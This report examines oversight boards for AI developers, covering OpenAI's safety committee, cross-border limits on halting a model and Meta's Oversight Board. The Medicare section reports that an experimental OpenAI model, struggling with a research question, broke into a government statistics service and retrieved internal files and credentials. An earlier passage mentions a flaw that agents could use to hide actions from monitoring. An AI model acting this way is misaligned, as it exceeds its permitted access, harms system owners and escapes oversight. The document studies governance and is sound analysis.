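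The committee's sources of information may also have become less independent. In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new job covers both research and safety. OpenAI's research chief argued that this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That is plausible, but warnings to the directors now pass through someone who is also responsible for research. The European code discourages combining the two roles.

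The Financial Times went further and reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness Team. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) includes OpenAI's denial, in which the company said that the team still existed and that the leaders for each risk reported to Jain. Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle biological risk and hacking. The important question for the committee is whether anyone still gives it a complete picture of a model's risks.

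### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes OpenAI's statement that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies. OpenAI said their misconduct went beyond contact with the outside group and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

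The researchers believe the official reasons were a pretext. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the company's working norms at the time and were not the source of a leak to the news site The Information. They argued that nobody knows what is allowed if people can be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier.

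They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company, preserve people's ability to follow its models' written reasoning, let safety staff talk openly with outside experts, and set clear rules for working with outside organizations. OpenAI replied through a memo from a research leader, who strongly agreed with the recommendations. The public does not know whether the committee reviewed the dismissals, either before or after they happened.

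Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for these requests whether or not it meant it. To reassure the remaining staff, it would have to do something hard to fake, such as showing over time that fierce critics keep their jobs. He also accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't legally share. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to decide who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make an oversight board less effective, because employees who can't tell what could get them fired will be slower to send directors bad news. The committee could help by examining the evidence itself and telling staff whether the company had applied its rules fairly.

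On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

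Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements could still give the committee a source of information that managers don't fully control. This matters because, in an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

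### Which powers changed a decision

Private advice has the weakest record in these cases. Axon followed it on facial recognition, possibly because the company already had doubts, and ignored it on drones. Google ended its council before the members could give any advice.

The resignation of nine advisers probably helped to stop Axon's plan, but Axon could keep selling tasers without them. The threat by OpenAI's employees to leave was much stronger because it came from more than 90% of the staff, and the company could hardly have continued without them. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that employees' objections and departures often change AI companies' behavior, partly because the companies are afraid of losing talent. The researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra fit this argument. However, employees don't always push for more oversight, and in 2023 the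 same fear protected OpenAI's chief executive from his board.

When four OpenAI directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, they changed who ran the company for five days. The dismissal had some lasting effects, including new directors and an outside review, but it did not achieve what the four directors wanted. The power to halt a release may have changed OpenAI's decisions in 2026, but nobody outside the company can tell whether managers would have made the same choices without it.

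### Does 2023 show that such boards cannot work?

Time quotes the New York Times' verdict on Altman's return: "AI belongs to the capitalists now." A more careful version of this argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI's directors had full legal power over the chief executive.
2. They used it to protect the public from an unsafe decision.
3. Investors and employees defeated them.
4. Boards at other AI developers would face the same pressure.

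The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned the decision. In practice, their power was much more limited because they had no control over Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and could offer jobs to OpenAI's employees. They also lacked reliable information and a successor whom the staff would accept.

The OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman in 2023 probably weren't trying to stop a particular unsafe decision. Helen Toner, one of those directors, describes a loss of trust, and the WilmerHale review found no immediate concern about product safety. A board that told its staff "this model failed these tests" might have received more support than one that accused a popular leader of dishonesty without giving examples, though the 2023 case can't show whether it would have.

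Investors and employees defeated the directors, who made it easier by acting in a hurry, giving almost no reasons and misjudging the staff. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Better preparation would probably have improved the directors' chances, but it might not have been enough, since employees would still have had valuable shares to protect.

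The fourth premise is partly true. Employees of other leading developers also hold valuable shares, and those companies depend on a few large partners for computing power. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors in 2023 that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. A conflict of this kind was less likely then because shareholders elected most of Anthropic's directors. Now that the trust elects a majority, such a conflict is easier to imagine. But employees have much less to lose from a vetoed release than from the dismissal of a chief executive. A six-week delay means some lost revenue and prestige, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's employees thought they might lose the company.

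The argument gives a strong reason to doubt that a board can remove a popular chief executive when the staff oppose the removal, but it doesn't establish that oversight boards cannot work. Removing the chief executive is the last resort behind OpenAI's veto and Anthropic's trust. Toner and McCauley concluded that companies' self-governance would be unenforceable under the pressure of huge profits, and that governments had to take an active role. Their conclusion is more defensible than the claim that boards are useless, because a regulator could support a board whose orders managers refuse to follow.

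### Why public quarrels are a biased sample

Public fights between boards and managers, like presidential vetoes, usually happen when one side has misjudged the other. In 2023, for example, OpenAI board member Ilya Sutskever misjudged how employees would react when the board fired Sam Altman. A side that expects to lose may give way quietly, so outsiders never hear of the disagreement.

A count of public disputes can't show whether boards usually win or lose, because it leaves out disagreements settled in private. Suppose boards and managers disagree 100 times, and boards win two of the ten disagreements that become public. If managers gave way in 80 of the 90 private disagreements and boards gave way in the other ten, boards won 82 of the 100. If boards gave way in 80 and managers in ten, boards won only 12.

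Some committees have succeeded with far less attention than Google's council received in its single week. Schuett and colleagues report that an internal review committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They also mention a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leaders on AI. Cases in which management overruled a board without publicity are harder to find, because directors owe their companies confidentiality and employees may have signed agreements that limit what they can say after leaving.

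OpenAI's 2026 disclosures are selective in a different way. A company has good reason to announce a pause that makes it look careful, but no such reason to announce that its safety committee asked for a longer one and managers talked the members out of it.

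## Oversight when staff, subsidiaries and regulators are abroad

The boards and managers in those disputes worked mostly in the United States, under one country's law, but many developers are more spread out. A developer might have a Delaware parent company, a research subsidiary in London, a sales subsidiary in Dublin and users in Seoul. If the parent's board committee learned at 6 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco that a model gives real help to people who break into computer networks, and voted to halt it everywhere, it would be 2 a.m. on Saturday in London and Dublin.

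### How an order to halt a model reaches each country

If the board of directors has given the committee the power to halt a model, the committee's vote to do so binds the parent's managers. It doesn't bind either subsidiary, because each is a separate company with its own directors. The parent has to instruct the subsidiaries as their shareholder. OpenAI's committee is one corporate level further from the subsidiaries, because it belongs to the foundation that controls the parent.

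This legal route will often be unnecessary. If the model runs only on the parent's servers, an engineer in California can cut off access in all three cities within minutes. The law matters more if the London researchers can run their own copy of the model on their own computers, or if customers later claim damages because their service stopped.

| Place | Who has to act | How the parent can insist | What could get in the way |
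|---|---|---|---|
| London | The subsidiary's directors and managers, who employ the researchers | A shareholder's resolution, or new directors | The directors' duties to their own company |
| Dublin | The subsidiary's directors, whose company signed the customer contracts | The same | Claims from customers |
| Seoul | The parent's own engineers | An ordinary instruction to staff | Copies of the model that users have already downloaded |

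British directors must promote the success of their own company and use independent judgment, so they can't simply follow orders from a parent company in California. This hardly matters when the subsidiary is financially healthy, because British law defines success by the benefit to shareholders and the parent is the only shareholder. Under the standard rules for British companies, the parent can also direct the subsidiary's board by special resolution, which a sole shareholder can sign the same day. Dismissing a director who still refuses may take longer, because the statutory procedure requires 28 days' notice and a meeting. Many parents give themselves a faster method in the subsidiary's articles of association. Irish law is similar.

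A real conflict arises if the halt could bankrupt the subsidiary. Suppose the Dublin company has €30 million in cash and would owe its customers €50 million if their service stopped. Its directors would then have to consider its creditors' interests, and could be personally liable if they failed to. The parent can solve this by promising to pay the claims, but it should do so before it needs the directors' help.

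Employment law is little obstacle to a halt, because an order to stop using a model is an ordinary instruction that the London managers can give without consulting anyone. Closing the team that built the model may require consultation. A British employer that plans to dismiss 20 or more people at one site within 90 days must start consulting their representatives at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if it plans to dismiss 100 or more. Ireland also requires 30 days. Neither country has works councils like Germany's, which are elected staff bodies whose consent employers need for some decisions, including whether to introduce technology that can monitor employees. If the developer had a laboratory in Munich with a works council, the committee could halt a model there at once but might wait months for consent to install software that logs what researchers do with it.

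Parent companies also have a legal reason to avoid supervising their subsidiaries closely. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue a British mining company in England over pollution from its Zambian subsidiary's copper mine. A parent can owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms if the parent takes an active part in supervising the work that harmed them. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise a parent's safety committee to leave the details to the subsidiary, but this makes little sense for most AI developers, because the parent usually builds and runs the model itself and could be liable anyway.

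### What foreign members may see

Directors are responsible for knowing what happens in their company's operations abroad. In 2013 a Delaware judge, Leo Strine, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the independent directors of Puda Coal, a company whose operations were in China. Its chairman had transferred the main subsidiary to himself, and the directors had failed to notice for more than a year. Strine thought the directors of such a company needed to be in China often and have the language skills to check what managers told them. He ruled only that the case could continue and did not decide whether the directors were liable. His standard would still be demanding for a committee that oversees laboratories on three continents.

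Secrecy rules can keep information from even a diligent board member. Under US export controls, showing controlled source code or technical data to a foreign citizen who is not a permanent US resident counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. Whether the company needs a license depends on the technology and the country, so it would need one far less often for a British member than for a Chinese member. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule extending the controls to the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, but it announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Most board papers contain neither weights nor code, and a summary of test results will usually be safe to share.

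Classified information is a harder problem. US government specialists have helped developers test what their models know about nuclear weapons, and some details of these tests are secret. The government normally gives security clearances only to US citizens, so a foreign member may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence. On a committee of two Americans and two foreigners, the Americans might be able to tell the others only whether the model had passed or failed. The four votes would then reflect only two people's judgment, much as when board members copy the chief executive. Meta's Oversight Board also has members from many countries, but they seldom need classified information to judge a post.

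Data protection law is less restrictive than managers may suggest. If an incident involves customers' conversations, the Dublin company needs a legal basis for sending them to California, usually contract terms that the European Commission has approved. It can often avoid this requirement by removing anything that identifies a customer. A committee deciding whether to halt a model rarely needs to know who typed what, so privacy law probably doesn't justify withholding a whole incident report.

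### Protection for staff who report concerns

The committee may first hear of a danger from an employee abroad, whose legal protection depends largely on where they work. The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers at private companies, but it has many narrower ones, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company went public, but a warning that a model is dangerous wouldn't qualify unless it also concerned something like misleading investors. California's SB 53 protects some of these warnings when they come from employees who handle the most serious risks.

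US whistleblower protections also tend not to apply abroad. Meng-Lin Liu, a compliance officer for Siemens in China, claimed that the company dismissed him for reporting corruption. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law he relied on, did not protect him from retaliation abroad.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of many kinds of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. A company that dismisses someone who made a report must prove it had another reason. The directive also protects non-executive board members, whom SB 53 usually leaves out, so an outside director of the Dublin subsidiary could have better protection than a member of the parent's own committee. Britain, which left the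 EU before the directive's deadline, relies on a 1998 law that protects workers who report dangers to health and safety but usually not outside directors.

Strong local protection for whistleblowers can inadvertently keep a warning from reaching the parent company. The European Commission holds that a subsidiary with 250 or more workers needs its own reporting channel, even if the parent has one for the whole group. Staff who run the channel generally can't reveal who made a report without that person's consent. A subsidiary in Dublin could therefore handle a complaint properly without its parent in California ever hearing of it. The parent's committee can reduce this risk by asking every subsidiary to pass on the substance of serious safety reports without the names.

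### Microsoft's test in India

These laws show where an order or a warning could be held up. Four cases give some idea of whether a board's remit, its information, its authority or the notice to a regulator fails in practice. Like the public disputes between boards and managers, these cases are a biased sample, so they can't show how often each one fails. None involves a subsidiary that refused its parent's order to halt a model, so they don't test how the law would handle such a refusal.

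The first case involves two US companies and users in India. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board, a joint management body that it shared with OpenAI and that was not independent. The companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or "downstream deployment", meaning their use in another product. According to the paper, the board had reviewed GPT-4, among other models.

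In November 2022, Microsoft publicly tested its Bing chatbot in India, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The chatbot reportedly used an early version of GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told the New York Times that Microsoft had not waited for the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed his account.

If the reports are correct, the joint board's remit covered the test but nobody obtained its approval. OpenAI's own directors didn't hear about the test from Sam Altman. An employee mentioned it to Tasha McCauley as she left a board meeting in December 2022. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, she later testified that Altman had once told the directors that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the safety board when only one had. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is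 putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the India deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal in 2023. Even with full information, OpenAI's directors could not have given Microsoft orders and would have had to rely on a contract or persuasion.

Microsoft's test of the chatbot in India produced useful warnings. Users there complained about its behavior months before Microsoft offered it more widely in February 2023. After the wider release, it behaved so strangely in long conversations that the company limited them to five turns. Microsoft did not initially disclose the test or what it learned from it, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. A safety review might still have approved the test, and there is no sign that it seriously harmed anyone.

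Microsoft had a similar failure in April 2024, this time with its own staff. Researchers in Beijing published a model called WizardLM-2 without the safety tests that company policy required, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Microsoft had the authority to take the model down and did so, but others had already downloaded copies.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

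DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, gave its outside reviewers unusually good access and more freedom to publish than most oversight boards at AI developers have had. In 2016 it asked nine unpaid experts, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, to examine its health work. They could question staff, commission their own audits and publish a report every year, without signing confidentiality agreements.

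Their remit was too narrow to cover the most serious problem. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, partly because it hadn't properly told patients about this use of their records. The legal duty belonged to the hospitals. The regulator could investigate how both organizations handled the data, but the reviewers oversaw only DeepMind, which had appointed them after the transfers began.

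The reviewers also had no authority over the company's structure. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division, and that the review panel would probably not suit a global project. It then closed the panel. Google could have kept the panel for British patients and added other reviewers for places such as the United States, where a group of British experts would have been a strange choice. Instead, the panel closed as control was moving abroad, which gave British patients more reason to want oversight.

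### The Huawei oversight board

Britain instead put a government official in charge of an oversight board for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in Banbury, near Oxford, where engineers checked its equipment for security flaws before British phone networks used it. The staff had British security clearances, but Huawei employed them and paid for the center. A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the government created the board the next year.

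The head of Britain's cybersecurity agency chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government and the phone companies. Accountants checked every year whether the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The board reported annually to the prime minister's national security adviser, and the government published the reports.

Access to information and publication both worked well. In its 2018 report, the board concluded that it could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment posed no risk to national security. Among other problems, engineers couldn't confirm that the source code they inspected matched the software running in British networks. The next year's report found no material progress on those problems. This public body criticized Huawei even though the company paid for the inspections and had an executive on the board,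 which suggests that company funding doesn't always prevent public criticism when someone else controls the chair and publication.

The board had much less authority in Shenzhen, where Huawei wrote its software. It could describe poor engineering there but couldn't order anyone to fix it. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improvements, and the 2020 report found some progress, but still only enough for limited assurance. The government had more power because it could control what British phone companies bought. In July 2020 it told them to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had. It acted mainly because new US sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips and design tools that British experts trusted, so the decision is poor evidence of the board's influence.

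A similar board for a foreign AI developer would depend on the company not wanting to lose the host country's market. Britain had that leverage over Huawei, but a smaller country might not have it over a leading US developer. A board chaired by a government official is also independent only of the company, so its members may be slow to criticize a model that their own government wants to use.

### The Medicare breach

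In the most recent case, OpenAI discovered the problem itself but took weeks to tell the Australian government. In June 2026, it was testing an experimental model that it never intended to release. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model struggled, it broke into a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It ran commands and retrieved internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

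Documents released to Australia's parliament show where the news was delayed, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Time taken | Who knew by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to its discovery in a review of old test runs | About eight weeks | OpenAI's security team |
| From the discovery to an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | About four weeks | Nobody in Australia, because the email went to an inbox for tips from the public |
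| From the email's arrival to the first person reading it | A day and a half | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| From then to the prime minister's office | About eight days | The central government |

OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking facts is reasonable, but the email was still not fully accurate. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but the company's statement later that month listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Altman also met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September and did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

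Australia's government was also at fault. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that its systems had not detected the intrusion and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to find out why. After reading the email, Services Australia took another 11 days to contact OpenAI for details. But until the email arrived, the government depended entirely on the company to tell it about the intrusion.

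The model in the Medicare case was still in research, so a board committee that reviewed only releases would have had no reason to look at it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a wider remit, but it is unclear when its members learned of the breach or whether they pressed managers to tell Australia sooner. In November, OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, but this model had not yet reached the first review. The company's newer ban on live internet access during frontier training addresses the danger more directly.

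Australia also had limited power over the people responsible. A task force is examining whether anyone broke the law, but Australian computer crime offenses generally require that a person knew the access was unauthorized, and OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know about it until August. Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologized and supported mandatory reporting of such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

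The incident reports that California and New York require go to state officials, so those laws wouldn't have guaranteed Australia any notice. Without waiting for a new law, an oversight board could require managers to tell any affected foreign government within 72 hours of discovering a breach and to copy the notice to the board. Services Australia would then have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach.

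## The record of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a longer public record than any other external board at a technology company. Since January 2021 it has ruled on posts by Facebook and Instagram users from Brazil to Myanmar and published its reasons. It has no say in whether Meta releases an AI model, but it has run into two problems that an external board at any global company could face. It depends on the company's money, and some of its rulings anger foreign governments.

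Mark Zuckerberg approved the board in November 2018, during a crisis at Facebook. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of users, and critics blamed Facebook for letting hatred of the Rohingya minority spread in Myanmar before the army's massacres. *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) traces the board to that crisis. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer at New York University, is a member of the board, and Kate Klonick, a law professor, studied it from inside the company while Facebook was setting it up.

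### How the board works

Meta pays into a trust, and the trust owns the small Delaware company that runs the board. According to the Oversight Board, Meta can't take back money it has paid in, and the trustees can spend it only on the board. A charter sets out the board's powers, and bylaws cover its procedures and deadlines.

Facebook chose the four original co-chairs and worked with them to pick the other founding members. The board now does its own recruiting, as one founding member explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Members can serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decided a case, a protection that Schuett and colleagues recommended.

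A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can take the case to the board, and Meta can refer cases too. The board picks the few it expects to have the most lasting effect, according to The Living Library. A panel of five decides each case by majority, and the full board reviews the draft decision. At least one panel member comes from the post's region, and translators and briefings on the country help the panel understand the post. The members apply both Meta's rules and international human rights law, so they can find that Meta followed a rule correctly but that the rule itself is wrong.

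If a minority of the panel disagrees, the board publishes the minority's reasons, but not the panel members' names or votes. Anonymity makes dissent safer, especially for a member who lives under a government that a ruling might anger. It also stops outsiders from checking whether some members nearly always side with Meta.

### Orders, advice and local law

The board can give Meta orders about individual posts and accounts, but only advice about policy.

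| What the board issues | Who can start it | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on a post or account | A user or Meta | Carry it out, unless that could break the law |
| Recommendation attached to a ruling | The board | Reply publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse |
| Policy advisory opinion | Only Meta | Reply publicly, but it can refuse |

A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the board's orders and its recommendations. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with beatings in a speech on Facebook. Meta left the video up, and the board ordered the company to remove it. Yoshino recalls that members waited nervously, because Hun Sen could have blocked Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta removed the video but refused to follow the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Cambodia's government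 banned the board's members from the country.

Under the charter, Meta doesn't have to carry out a ruling if doing so could violate the law. The bylaws also exclude cases in which a ruling could expose Meta to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions. If a country makes it a crime to insult its king, for example, the board can't force Meta to show such insults there. It can still press Meta to tell users what happened. On the board's advice, Meta now gives users a more specific notice when it removes a post because a government reported it as illegal. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) puts the share of such users who get a notice at close to 100%.

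The legal exception would restrict an AI safety board much less than it restricts Meta's board. Restoring a post can be a crime in some countries, but withholding a model would rarely be one unless a government had ordered the developer to supply it.

### What the numbers show

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian lawyer, is a member of the board. By the board's count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Meta says it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, but a response can be a refusal, and Turner's summary gives no adoption rate.

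The 75% figure is a weak measure of how much Meta changed. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, an Engadget article, describes the figure more cautiously as agreement to at least some changes. The board's tracking has included a category for advice that Meta said it already followed, without publishing proof. Yoshino and Lemos don't say whether the 75% includes such cases. If Meta adopted 75 of 100 recommendations, but had already planned 30 of those changes and another 20 affected only the wording of a help page, the board would have brought about 25 important changes.

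The evidence is much better for individual posts, because Meta makes its original decision before it knows whether the board will take the case. Outsiders can compare that decision with what the company did once the board was involved. They can rarely do this with a committee that reviews model releases in private. In October 2020, for example, an automated system removed a Brazilian woman's Instagram photographs showing symptoms of breast cancer. Facebook restored them after the board took the case, then asked the board to drop it because there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway and recommended that Facebook tell users when an automated system has removed their posts.

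Yoshino thinks that many of the rulings only caught careless mistakes that anyone at Meta would have recognized if they had looked properly, and that the recommendations have had more effect. Klonick was surprised by how useful the recommendations were. She reports that senior people at Meta who had tried to kill the board came to like it, partly because it does difficult thinking for the company's policy staff. Their change of mind is encouraging, but managers may also like a board because it seldom asks for anything they would hate to do.

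Yoshino's main example of successful advice comes from a case involving an altered video of President Biden, after which Meta began labeling manipulated media much more widely. Yet in September 2026 the board ordered Meta to remove two AI-made videos and found Meta's rules for such material fundamentally inadequate, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). One video falsely showed a Scottish politician saying something about refugees. Meta hadn't labeled it because the label still depended on uploaders disclosing that they had used AI, and this uploader hadn't.

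No outside study seems to have examined how the recommendations Meta adopted affected users. Researchers would need Meta's internal data for that, so nearly all the evidence comes from the company or the board.

### Which cases the board hears

Klonick guesses that the board takes about one case in 100,000. The board's first annual report, covering the period to the end of 2021, counted more than a million appeals and 20 decisions, or more than 50,000 appeals for each decision. Klonick thinks the usual complaint that the board hears too few cases is misguided, because Meta readily corrects simple errors and a well-chosen case can change the rule for everyone.

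Her defense works for posts because millions of them raise the same few questions. It would not work for frontier models, where a single bad release could cause the harm. But a developer releases far fewer models than Facebook has posts. The Oversight Board has published about three decisions a month, so a similar board could review every major release by one company, though each review would take much more work than a decision about a post.

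The appeals also don't reflect where Meta's users live. Nearly half of those the board received up to June 2021 came from the United States and Canada, whereas Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, put the share of Meta's users outside the United States at 95%. People appeal if they have heard of the board and expect it to help, so appeals don't necessarily show who has been harmed. The board can compensate when it chooses cases. Of eleven early cases, only two were about the United States alone, and the others involved countries such as India, Russia and Armenia. An AI board that relied on complaints would need to do the same, or it would learn mostly about harms to English speakers.

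### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta made the biggest change to its content rules since the board began work. It ended its fact-checking program in the United States, dropped some protections for immigrants and LGBT people from its hate speech rules, and stopped looking for many kinds of violation, relying on user reports instead. Zuckerberg reportedly consulted only a handful of people at the company. He did not consult the board, and one of its co-chairs called the changes a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

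The board had no direct way to respond. Appeals to it concern whether individual posts stay up or come down, so nobody could appeal the end of a fact-checking program. It could have written a policy advisory opinion only if Meta had asked for one. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*, the board had four hate speech cases open when Zuckerberg announced the changes, so it delayed those decisions and used the cases to ask Meta a new round of questions.

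A coalition of more than 250 campaigners and civil society groups wanted the members to resign together. It argued that staying would help Meta hide its disregard for human rights behind a board with no real power. The co-chairs replied that they would keep issuing binding rulings and recommendations that Meta had to answer. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, the board later criticized the overhaul and urged Meta to consider its possible harmful effects. It could not make Meta reverse the changes. Later in 2025, Meta asked for the board's opinion on how to expand Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, around the world, but not on whether it should have dropped fact-checkers.

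The members' choice to stay was defensible. A mass resignation would have brought Meta a few days of bad publicity, which the company had just shown it could withstand, and would have ended the only binding outside review of its decisions. But the coalition was right about the limits of the board's power. The board can order Meta to reverse a single decision, but Zuckerberg can change the rules behind millions of decisions without telling the board. An AI safety board could avoid this weakness if the developer needed the board's consent to change its safety policy.

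### One company's money

Meta put $130 million into the trust at the start and promised another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had reduced its funding significantly that year, had signaled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

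On 28 May the board announced that Meta had agreed to fund it through 2028. Carozza adds in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta renewed its promises to refer difficult cases and reply to recommendations. But Quartz reported that only part of the 2028 money had reached the board by then, because the two sides had not agreed on the board's future.

An irrevocable trust protects the money already in it but does not secure the next payment. If a trust holds enough for two years, its board can anger the company and still pay its staff for that time. As the balance falls, members have more reason to worry about the company's next funding commitment. The founding member who wrote in Just Security considers having Meta as the only funder a vulnerability but thinks it hasn't compromised the board's independence. The board's criticism of the 2025 changes,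 made while it depended on Meta, supports that view. The cuts came a year later, but they may not have been a punishment. Platformer attributes them to shifting priorities and the cost of AI infrastructure, and Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) notes that Meta was also dismantling much of its other content moderation.

The board would like to work for other companies too. Klonick talked to people at TikTok, YouTube and several other companies that had considered a board of their own, and most felt they didn't need one because their reputations weren't suffering as Facebook's had. Yoshino approached companies himself, and they repeatedly turned him down. He thinks they saw the board as under Meta's control, worried about confidentiality and didn't want to give a competitor the credit. They could also read its published opinions for free. If the board were starting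 today, he would have many companies pay for it from the beginning. Meta hasn't let it work for anyone else so far, according to the Engadget article on the board's future.

### What members propose for AI developers

In 2026, several members urged AI developers to create similar boards. Yoshino and Lemos want external boards that make specific decisions and publish their reasoning. They say the funding should be irrevocable, and members should come from all over the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. They also want some decisions to bind the company, which would have to reply publicly to the rest. They credit Anthropic with doing more than most of its peers but criticize its trust for secrecy, one-year terms and the shareholders' power to override it.

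Suzanne Nossel, who joined the board in 2021, is more concerned with users. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she examines the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its model Claude to have. She found much guidance on how Claude should behave but no recourse for users if it behaved badly. She would add clear rules, explanations for decisions that affect people, a way to contest them, and an independent body to review the company's choices. She admits that the Oversight Board's own powers are "sharply limited". In September, *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) drew on her board experience again to assess what AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. A developer would likewise have to give up some of its power before it had a release it badly wanted to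 ship.

The founding member's essay proposes the biggest changes to the existing model. It calls for a body that can anticipate risks instead of waiting for cases, paid for by an industry-wide fund. It also proposes letting the Oversight Board present its annual report directly to Meta's board of directors and make it available to shareholders before their annual meeting. Such reporting would achieve less at Meta than at most companies, since Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

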